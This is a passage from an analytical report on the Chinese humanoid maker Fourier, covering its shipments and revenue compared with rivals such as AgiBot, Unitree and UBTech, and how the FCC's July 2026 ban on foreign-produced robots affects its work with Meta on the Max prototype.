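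Fourier's venture investors have reason to be impatient, because the company is more than ten years old and venture funds normally have to return money to their own investors within a set period. A listing would let the funds sell their shares without making Fourier or Gu buy any back.

Private fundraising may also have become harder. People in the industry told 凤凰网 that investors had recently stopped investing in robot companies without a major technical breakthrough. Fourier does not appear to have raised a new round in 2026, so Runyang's investment is the latest known. A new round at a lower price would trigger Runyang's full-ratchet protection, so Fourier and its older shareholders have a strong reason to avoid one.

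## Shipments and revenue: Fourier's place among China's humanoid makers

Fourier does not publish its sales, so its rank among humanoid makers depends on estimates by market research firms. Omdia ranked it sixth in the world in 2025, in figures repeated by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC's count may put it no higher than sixteenth. By either count, Fourier shipped at most a few hundred humanoids. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that started more than seven years after Fourier, shipped over 5,000.

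### Three counts of 2025

Omdia put Fourier's share at 2% of a world total of about 13,000 robots, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That is about 260 robots, or 195 to 325 allowing for rounding. China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* gives a wider Omdia range, 150 to 500, for a group of makers that includes Fourier.

The table compares Omdia's figures with IDC's and Counterpoint Research's. Omdia's numbers for the three leaders come from TechNode (2026). Counterpoint's come from its own *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), and IDC's come from Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026) and CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). Where a firm published only a percentage, the table shows the number of robots calculated from it.

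| Robots in 2025 | Omdia | Counterpoint | IDC | Maker's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | About 13,000 | About 16,000 | Nearly 18,000 | |
| AgiBot | 5,168 | About 5,100 | About 5,200 | Cites Omdia |
| Unitree | 4,200 | About 4,300 | About 5,000 | Over 5,500 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | Just over 800 | 400 to 1,000 | 1,079, full-size only |
| Leju | About 500 | About 800 | About 1,000 | |
| Tesla | 150 to 500 | Just under 800 | Internal testing only | |
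| Fourier | About 260 | Not in the top five | Not in any listed group | |

The research firms agree closely on AgiBot but on few other makers. Omdia's figure for Unitree is 1,300 robots below Unitree's own, a gap about five times Omdia's estimate for Fourier. IDC counts twice as many robots as Omdia does for Leju, a Shenzhen maker.

IDC's count is the least favorable to Fourier. Tarre lists 15 Chinese makers in four groups by size, the smallest of which shipped "more than 100 units" each, and Fourier is not among them. Either IDC found that Fourier shipped 100 or fewer, or the published list was incomplete. Fourier had delivered over 100 GR-1s by April 2025 and later more than 100 GR-2s, but those totals cover more than one year, so they don't show which explanation is right. Fourier's sixth-place ranking therefore depends on one firm's estimate of a very small number of shipments.

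### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. IDC includes robots on wheels, and two-legged models brought in 66.3% of the revenue it measured. Its definition would cover Fourier's wheeled GRW, which a survey limited to robots with legs would leave out.

Shipment totals also combine robots of different sizes. Only about 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots were full-size, according to CGTN. UBTech counts a robot as full-size if it is over 160 centimetres tall, is not remote-controlled and is not a toy, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The GR-1, GR-2 and GR-3 would all pass the height test, while the N1 would be about 30 centimetres too short. A total that counts a GR-3 and a small robot for stage shows equally is a poor measure of how much engineering or money went into either.

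Another problem is whether to count robots that makers keep for themselves. Counterpoint Research ranked Tesla fifth in the world by "installations", apparently including robots that Tesla made for itself. IDC described Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. A count limited to sales would leave out such robots, including the ones Fourier takes to exhibitions.

Counting orders can also inflate a total. IDC estimated that buyers had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, about twice as many as makers shipped that year. Buyers may cancel some of those orders or spread deliveries over several years.

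Research firms often depend on what makers tell them, and makers' figures sometimes change. In September 2026 AgiBot told 第一财经 that it had shipped over 8,600 robots in the first half of the year. A month later it gave the figure as 9,700 and credited Counterpoint, according to the Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot must know how many robots left its factory, so it probably counted them differently each time. Listed companies such as UBTech and Unitree are easier to check because they have to publish accounts.

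All these differences carried over into 2026. For the first half of the year there are at least four totals:

| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the first, second and fourth of these, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the third. An industry alliance has some interest in reporting a high total, but its count may also include small or cheap machines that the other counts exclude.

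Estimates of China's share of the world market also differ, from 77.9% in IDC's report to over 97% in Smart Analytics Global's. Both figures can be true because IDC's is for robots shipped within China, while the other is for robots from Chinese makers, wherever the buyers are. For 2025 as a whole, Barclays put Chinese robots at around 85% of the world total, according to Fortune (2026). MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, put the country's share of production at about 90%. By any of these measures, Fourier's main competitors are Chinese.

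### How many robots Fourier could have shipped in 2026

Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids between July and September 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Counterpoint figures reported in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). AgiBot had 28.8% of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1%, UBTech 19.8%, Booster Robotics 5.3% and Galbot 5%. Fourier and all other makers together had the remaining 15%.

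Since Fourier was not in the top five, it cannot have shipped more than Galbot:

16,000 × 0.05 = 800 robots

A similar limit applies to the first half of the year, when Leju was fifth with 650 robots, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), so Fourier can have shipped at most about 1,450 humanoids in nine months. It probably shipped far fewer, because the makers outside the top five shared only about 2,400 robots in the third quarter. If Fourier had kept up the pace that Omdia estimated for 2025, it would have shipped about 195 in nine months, or half a percent of the world total. To keep its 2% share, it would have had to ship about 760. Reports in November that the company was short of money and had cut research staff make such growth less plausible but don't rule it out.

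UBTech's rise shows that a maker can still move up quickly. Its market share implies shipments of about 970 robots in the first half, when it held 4.4%, and nearly 3,200 in the third quarter. Over the same period, the combined share of AgiBot and Unitree fell from about three-quarters to 55%. But the makers outside the top five gained almost nothing, as their combined share rose only from 14% to 15%. UBTech had a large factory business and a stock market listing to pay for its expansion, and Fourier has neither.

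### Fourier compared with four rivals

| | Fourier | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTech | Galbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2015 | 2023 | 2016 | 2012 | 2023 |
| Shipped in 2025 | About 260 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 1,000 | 400 to 1,000 |
| Shipped, first half of 2026 | Under 650 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 970 | Over 1,100 |
| Revenue | Not public | 1.05 billion yuan (2025); nearly 2 billion (first half of 2026) | About 1.7 billion yuan (2025); 1.817 billion (first nine months of 2026) | 820 million yuan from full-size humanoids (2025) | Not stated |
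| Price of a humanoid | Not listed | At most about 205,000 yuan on average | From about $5,900 | About 760,000 yuan on average | Not stated |
| Main customers | Hospitals (mostly medical machines), laboratories, makers of AI | Entertainment, shops, electronics and car-parts factories | Research, education, consumers | Car and electronics factories | Pharmacies, factories |
| Stock market | Unlisted; no prospectus by November 2026 | Preparing a listing | Listed in Shanghai in 2026 | Listed in Hong Kong since 2023 | About $300 million raised by spring 2026 |

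The 2025 shipment figures come from Omdia, except Galbot's, which come from IDC. The 2026 shipment figures come from Counterpoint. Unitree's 2025 revenue comes from its August 2026 listing document. The averages for AgiBot and UBTech are revenue divided by the number of robots. AgiBot also has other income, so its robots must sell for less on average than the table shows.

The makers rank differently by revenue than by shipments. UBTech's 1,079 full-size humanoids were only about 6% of the robots shipped worldwide, but they brought in $118 million, more than a quarter of IDC's $440 million estimate for global revenue. A company could therefore have a respectable business selling a few hundred large robots at a high price.

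If Fourier sold 260 humanoids in 2025, they brought in roughly 45 million yuan at the average price implied by IDC's totals (about $24,400 per robot), or 200 million yuan at UBTech's average price. The true figure may lie outside this range, since nobody knows how many of the 260 were small N1s, and the estimate excludes Fourier's medical sales. Even 200 million yuan is less than a fifth of AgiBot's revenue for the year.

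Unitree also has the advantage of being profitable. It made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Global Times. That revenue includes sales of its four-legged robots. A company with profits on that scale can cut prices or develop a new model without asking investors first, while Fourier has paid for much of its humanoid work with investors' money.

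AgiBot has been working on a Hong Kong listing. According to a Japanese survey of the industry (Aichi Prefecture, 2026), in the spring of 2026 it was also preparing a back-door listing, in which a company goes public through a company that is already listed. If AgiBot succeeds, three of Fourier's largest Chinese competitors will be able to sell shares to the public.

A listing can also hurt the rest of the industry. 第一财经 reported in late August that Unitree's market value had fallen by nearly 200 billion yuan and that investors expected this to affect the valuations of unlisted robot companies. The loss was about 25 times Runyang's 8 billion yuan valuation of Fourier. Unitree is now a less encouraging precedent for investors who had hoped to sell Fourier shares at a similar price.

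### Do Chinese humanoids cost a fraction of American ones?

The analyst Chen Jing told the Global Times that a Chinese humanoid costs a fraction of a comparable American one, but gave no prices. Available prices support the claim much better for small robots than for large ones.

The cheapest humanoid from a Chinese maker is Noetix's Bumi, at under $1,600. Counterpoint Research describes such robots as built for conversation and movement, with little ability to do jobs. Unitree's R1 started at about $5,900 at its July 2025 launch, and its larger G1 costs roughly $13,500 to $16,000. UBTech's full-size robots brought in about $109,000 each in 2025, a figure that may include software and installation.

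The Californian company 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, at $20,000 in October 2025. The R1 started at less than a third of NEO's price and the G1 costs two-thirds to four-fifths of it, while UBTech's average price is more than five times NEO's. NEO's launch price may not have covered the cost of making it, and a factory robot needs to be stronger than a home robot, but these figures don't show that Chinese robots are always far cheaper.

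Many American humanoids hardly had a market price to compare. By IDC's count, Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics had each shipped only tens of robots, mostly for pilot tests. The first few dozen machines of any kind are expensive, so part of China's advantage may come simply from making thousands.

The claim is more convincing for manufacturing costs, because Chinese makers can buy motors and gears from nearby factories that already produce them in quantity. But the claim doesn't show how much Meta saved by working with Fourier. The GR-2 and GR-3 have no list price, and Fourier spreads its tooling and design costs over far fewer robots than AgiBot or Unitree does.

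### An early entrant that others overtook

Fourier began producing the GR-1 in December 2023, when AgiBot was ten months old. Two years later, AgiBot was shipping about twenty humanoids for every one Fourier shipped. By mid-2026, Fourier no longer appeared in the published rankings. Leju, which Omdia had ranked two places above Fourier, by then had a factory in Guangdong that could make 10,000 robots a year, according to Aichi Prefecture.

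The gap is smaller among large robots. Fourier's estimated 260 is a fifth of AgiBot's 1,300 full-size humanoids and about a quarter of UBTech's 1,079. This comparison is fairer for the GR series, but some of Fourier's 260 may have been N1s, which would widen the gap.

High shipments also don't prove that a rival's robots are useful. According to IDC figures reported by 第一财经, 83.8% of humanoids in 2025 went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data. The share was still 69% in the first half of 2026. AgiBot's X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. MERICS quotes UBTech's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". A company that had skipped the market for show robots would not necessarily be behind in making robots that can do useful work.

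But selling more robots helps a maker whatever the robots are used for. Parts get cheaper, repairs reveal weak joints, and each robot can record training data. Sales to schools and theatres helped AgiBot and Unitree pay for their next models, and both are now moving into work that Fourier also wants. Shops, theme parks and other public places provided most of the growth in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shipments suggest that Fourier was early but lost its lead, and when it showed the GR Mini, its robot for guiding visitors, in July 2026, its competitors already had robots in such places.

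### A specialist in care

Fourier could reasonably say that it is not competing on volume. IDC analyst Li Junlan expects the leading makers to keep their advantage and smaller ones to need a specific use for their robots, CGTN reports. Rehabilitation is an obvious one for Fourier, whose RehabHub is already in more than 300 Chinese rehabilitation departments. The Malaysian rehabilitation centre's order alone is worth on the order of ten million yuan, about as much as AgiBot earns from 50 humanoids.

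But that order was mainly for medical machines, and the market for care humanoids is tiny. Counterpoint Research estimates that entertainment, data production and research made up more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and logistics 5%. That leaves less than 3%, or about 660 robots worldwide, for everything else. The service category may include some care robots, but care was too small to have its own category.

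Fourier may face competition when this market grows. UBTech has launched the UWORLD brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home, which is close to what Fourier wants the GR-3 to do. Galbot's wheeled S1 can carry up to 50 kilograms, about three times as much as Fourier's GRW. Galbot designed the S1 for factories and warehouses, so it may not be safe around patients, but strength is one thing Fourier's care robots lack.

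Fourier specializes in rehabilitation equipment. It is unclear whether it is also a specialist in care humanoids, because it has not published its humanoid sales to hospitals and care homes. The answer also depends on whether those customers find the GR-3 useful enough to order more.

### A supplier of bodies for other companies' AI

Fourier's work building robots for other companies' AI sets it apart more than its shipments do. Max is the best-known example. Nvidia developed GR00T N1 mainly on the GR-1, GigaAI has agreed to supply control policies for Fourier's robots, and people in the industry say Fourier built a few prototypes for Amazon's cloud business. A technology company with its own model might prefer a hardware partner that doesn't compete with it, and some of Fourier's larger rivals want to sell their own AI. AgiBot planned to release a new model called GO-3 in autumn 2026, and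 Galbot has developed its own models for factory work.

But Unitree offers much the same thing with the H2 Plus, its reference robot for developers who use Nvidia's software. Because many teams work with the same robot, a program written by one should run on another's with little change. Unitree can also support the H2 Plus with the profits from thousands of other robots. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had moved its main tests from the GR-1 to other hardware, including Unitree's G1.

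Fourier and Meta changed Max's proportions, head and hands for a single customer. Such custom work serves companies that need a robot with a particular face or height, which a standard model can't provide. But it grows slowly, because each new customer takes up engineers' time and may order only a handful of robots.

A large order from one of those customers would change Fourier's business substantially. If Meta ordered 1,000 robots, that would be nearly four times Omdia's estimate of Fourier's total shipments in 2025. But Meta says it has no current plan to sell the prototypes, and it would have little reason to order that many for research. For now, supplying robot bodies is Fourier's best chance to regain ground from its larger rivals, but that business depends on customers whose own products may never reach the market or may not be allowed into the United States.

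## What US law allows for a robot made in Shanghai

Since 28 July 2026, there has been almost no legal way to sell a new humanoid made in Shanghai in the United States. That day the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States, and new equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC (2026) made one exception in its public notice, DA 26-786, for robots that receive a "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

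A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent its findings to the FCC on 27 July. The law then required the FCC to update the list. The robot entry is based on place of production and doesn't name companies, as older entries do with Huawei. It therefore doesn't mention Fourier, and it applies equally to an American company with a factory in Japan. But CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* described China as the target, which is hard to dispute because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids.

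### Which robots the rule covers

The rule applies only to robots that meet every condition in its definition, and Max appears to meet them all. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) includes the full definition.

| Condition | Max |
|---|---|
| Can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground | Has legs |
| Works at a distance from a human operator, using commands, sensor data or both | Meant to respond to voices and gestures |
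| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station | About 48 kg |
| Has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings | Cameras |
| Has a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second | Not reported, but very likely |
| Uses software, on board or elsewhere, to control movement, perception, data collection or remote operation | Runs such software on an Nvidia computer |

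The GR series humanoids and the wheeled GRW fit the definition too. The GR Nano may not, because it sits on a table.

Most of Fourier's medical business is probably safe. The definition excludes medical devices regulated under a section of US food and drug law, certain walking and mobility aids, and fixed robots for industrial or medical use. These exclusions should cover the exoskeletons and arm trainers. A GR-3 that chats with patients in a hospital would be excluded only if the robot itself were a regulated medical device.

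"Foreign-produced" has an unusual meaning here. It covers anything that would fail to qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules for government purchases. To qualify, a robot has to pass two tests:

- The maker must manufacture it in the United States.
- American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components, rising to 75% for robots delivered from 2029.

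K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) gives the later threshold as 70%. The 75% figure is better supported, because Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* cites the purchasing regulation directly for it and two other law firms give the same figure.

Parts from allied countries count as foreign, and parts of unknown origin generally do too. The test does not depend on where engineers designed the robot or wrote its software. A robot designed by Fourier could therefore fall outside the ban if it were built in Ohio from American parts, but the ban would cover one designed by Meta and built in Shanghai.

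### What the rule leaves alone

The ban applies to new models. People can keep using robots they already own, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). American laboratories that already own a GR-1 can therefore keep using it. The rule doesn't affect federal purchases, although separate purchasing rules may.

It is not clear whether Fourier obtained authorisation for any of its humanoids by 28 July, and having a robot finished or in a warehouse by then was not enough. The GR-3 appeared at CES in Las Vegas in January, but it could have done so without authorisation, because import rules let a company bring in up to 400 unauthorised devices of one model for trade shows. Max is very unlikely to have had authorisation, since Meta and Fourier were still building it.

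Authorised robots can also receive some updates. Even a security patch could otherwise have counted as a forbidden change to listed equipment, so the FCC's engineering office waived that restriction until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver applies to software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", as quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, including security fixes and updates that keep a robot compatible with other systems. It is less clear whether it covers updates that add new skills, such as loading a dishwasher.

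The waiver does not cover hardware changes. If an authorised robot's knees kept failing, its maker might not be able to fit a redesigned actuator to the robots it sells in the United States. This is a serious limit in an industry where companies bring out a new model every year or so.

Older models could also lose some of their protection. In 2025 the FCC created a procedure to stop further imports and sales of authorised equipment while letting owners keep using it. A separate FCC proposal to block such imports would not cover equipment listed after 2024, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so it would not affect robots for now.

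### The rule and Max, by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around the end of May 2026 | Work on Max probably begins |
| 23 July 2026 | FCC publishes a proposal to tighten imports of listed equipment for testing |
| 27 July 2026 | Security agencies send their findings on robots |
| 28 July 2026 | FCC adds foreign-produced robots to the Covered List, with immediate effect |
| Late August 2026 | Meta shows Max to employees |
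| September 2026 | Work on Max 2 begins |
| 1 January 2028 | Last day to apply for Conditional Approval |
| 1 January 2029 | Earliest end of the update waiver; American content threshold rises to 75% |

The rule came about two-thirds of the way through the work on Max, so it can't have influenced the decision to start. But Meta began Max 2, also with a Shanghai company, more than a month after the United States had closed its market to new robots made there. The simplest explanation is that Meta doesn't plan to sell the robot and so doesn't need authorisation. It may also expect to build any later product somewhere else.

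### Max in an American laboratory

If Max stays in Shanghai, the FCC's import rules don't apply to it. It isn't publicly known where Meta held the August demonstration or where the robot is now.

To bring Max into the United States, Meta would need to meet one of the FCC's conditions for importing radio equipment. One condition allows up to 4,000 unauthorised devices for testing, product development or assessing whether a product suits the market, as long as nobody offers them for sale. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, this limit applies separately to each generation of a model, so Max and Max 2 would each have their own allowance. If the FCC asked within a year, Meta would have to show which condition it relied on.

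It is less certain whether equipment on the Covered List can be imported under this condition. In 2022 the FCC decided that equipment refused authorisation because of the list could not be imported and could not use exemptions from the authorisation rules. But the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), published five days before the robot rule, acknowledged that the commission's import conditions "do not distinguish between covered equipment and non-covered equipment". It called this a loophole and proposed to close it. The proposal suggests that the loophole is still open, so Meta can probably import a few prototypes for research under the present rules. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* interprets the rules the same way.

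The proposal would cut the allowance from 4,000 to 40 for each listed model, unless the head of the FCC's engineering office approved more. Forty would still be more than enough for a project that seems to involve only a handful of robots. Another proposed change could matter more to Meta: the FCC would no longer accept market research as a reason to import listed equipment, on the grounds that nobody may sell it anyway. Engineers could still test Max's hands in a laboratory, but lending fifty families a robot each to see whether they liked it would exceed the limit and might not count as product development.

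Permission to import a robot doesn't automatically include permission to switch it on. The FCC treats the operation of unauthorised radio devices as a separate matter, including in the July proposals. Some laboratory use is very likely legal, because an import allowance for testing would make little sense if nobody could run the tests. But that is an inference from the import rule, and Meta would need a firmer answer before letting Max use Wi-Fi around an office.

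### A consumer robot made by Fourier in Shanghai

If Fourier built a home robot for Meta in Shanghai, Meta could not sell it in the United States without Conditional Approval, even under its own brand. Importing or selling it without that approval could lead to fines and seizure, and to prosecution if the violation was wilful.

The approval process is demanding. The maker has to explain why it doesn't already build the robot in the United States and submit a plan for doing so, with dates, planned investment, new jobs and factory space. It also has to disclose:

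- everyone who owns at least 5% of the company
- the nationality of its directors and executives
- any ownership, financing or influence by foreign governments
- the origin of every component, the design and the software
- who controls software updates

This would require Fourier to tell the US defence department more about its business than it has ever told the public. Its answers would also be awkward, because its shareholders include investors backed by the Shanghai government and the venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company.

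Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* calls approval "highly unlikely" for a company whose supply chain relies heavily on China, even if it promises to move production. The firm advises companies on such applications, so it has some interest in making them sound difficult, but past approvals support its view. Most of the companies that have won approval for other kinds of equipment are from the United States or allied countries. The Department of War has no published deadline for deciding, and its decisions are final.

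The federal government could still buy the robot. An individual may also import up to three unauthorised devices of certain kinds for personal use, though it isn't clear that a humanoid would qualify, and the FCC has asked whether to end this exception for listed equipment. Neither route could support a consumer business. Meta could also sell the robot in other countries, where the FCC has no authority, but it would give up its home market.

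### A robot assembled in the United States with Chinese actuators

Shipping parts to the US for assembly is the most promising route for Meta, but also the one on which the law is least settled. According to Sidley, an actuator sold on its own is not a covered robot, and the FCC's import rules generally exempt parts and subassemblies. The exemption ends when the parts amount to an "essentially completed device" that lacks only a cabinet or similar minor attachments. Fourier could therefore ship actuators to an American factory, but probably not a Max that is complete except for its face.

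The finished robot would still have to pass the test for American content. Suppose its components cost $20,000 in total. Foreign parts would have to cost less than

35% × $20,000 = $7,000

Excluding the hands, a robot with as many joints as the GR-3 needs 31 actuators. Even if every other part were American, the actuators could cost no more than about $225 each. From 2029 the limit would fall to about $160. Cameras, batteries or computer boards made abroad would use up part of the same allowance, even if an American company designed them.

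The Buy American rules generally waive the content test for commercially available off-the-shelf items, according to Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster. If the FCC applies that waiver to robots, a consumer model assembled in the United States could contain mostly Chinese parts. But K&L Gates, citing the FCC's published answers, writes that a robot escapes the ban only if American parts exceed 65% of its value. An off-the-shelf item must also normally have sold in substantial quantities already, which a new robot can't do until someone is allowed to sell it. A company that built a factory relying on this waiver would be taking a large risk. The testing company Element also warns that final assembly in the United States may not be enough.

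A different FCC rule bars some devices that contain processors or similar parts from companies named on the Covered List. Fourier's actuators contain electronics that might count as such parts, but Fourier is not on the list. If the government added it, the rule could bar devices that use the actuators, however little the actuators cost.

Even a robot that passes every test needs ordinary FCC authorisation before it goes on sale. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* confirms that foreign design does not rule out authorisation. Meta could therefore keep working with Fourier on the design while moving the manufacturing, but it would lose much of the cost advantage that made a Chinese partner attractive.

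### Security and access to parts

The agencies gave two reasons for the rule. One is that the United States could come to depend on foreign robots that another government might cut off. The other is that someone could take control of a networked robot or use it to spy on people. A hacked humanoid can record conversations, as a hacked phone can, and it can also move around a house and handle objects such as knives.

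The agencies had some evidence for the second concern. K&L Gates describes three cases from their findings:

- In early 2026 a flaw gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots, including live cameras, microphones and maps of the rooms.
- In September 2025 an attack, publicly linked to Unitree's robots, let an intruder take over one robot and search for others nearby.
- In April 2025 a report identified a possible built-in backdoor in a foreign-made four-legged robot.

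As K&L Gates describes them, none of these cases involved Fourier. They are relevant to Max because it has cameras and microphones and is a step towards a home robot.

The rule doesn't fit this evidence well, though. All three cases involved software or remote access, while the ban depends on where a robot is built and what its parts cost. A robot built in Texas from American parts could run insecure Chinese software and still fall outside the definition. A carefully secured robot from South Korea would need approval. Authorised models stay on sale even if they have the kind of flaw that worried the agencies. The content test makes much more sense as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which was the agencies' other aim.

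That aim creates a problem for American robot developers, who may struggle to find some parts in the US, as Meta has said. They can still import Chinese actuators for research, but the rule makes it difficult to sell robots that use them. A startup might develop its robot around cheap Chinese joints, then have to replace most of them, rewrite its control software and retrain its walking policy before it could sell any robots.

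Research groups may also lose access to cheap complete robots as today's authorised models go out of production. The approval process pushes companies to build factories in the US, which might eventually fill the gap. Until then, the rule probably slows American developers more than it slows Fourier, whose known customers are mostly outside the US.

### Approvals and political reaction

The FCC's July order lists Conditional Approvals granted to specific drones and routers in March and April 2026. There is no public sign that Meta or Fourier has sought one for a robot. This is only weak evidence that neither has applied, because companies apply by email and could keep their applications quiet until the FCC announces a decision. Meta would have little reason to apply for a prototype it doesn't intend to sell.

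Public reaction to the partnership was limited in the first few days. Liu and Tao reported no response from Congress and quoted support only from the Chinese side. They also did not mention whether Fourier needed a Chinese export licence for Max or its technical designs. The FCC's rules don't cover Chinese exports, so Max might need China's permission to leave Shanghai even if Meta could legally bring it into California.
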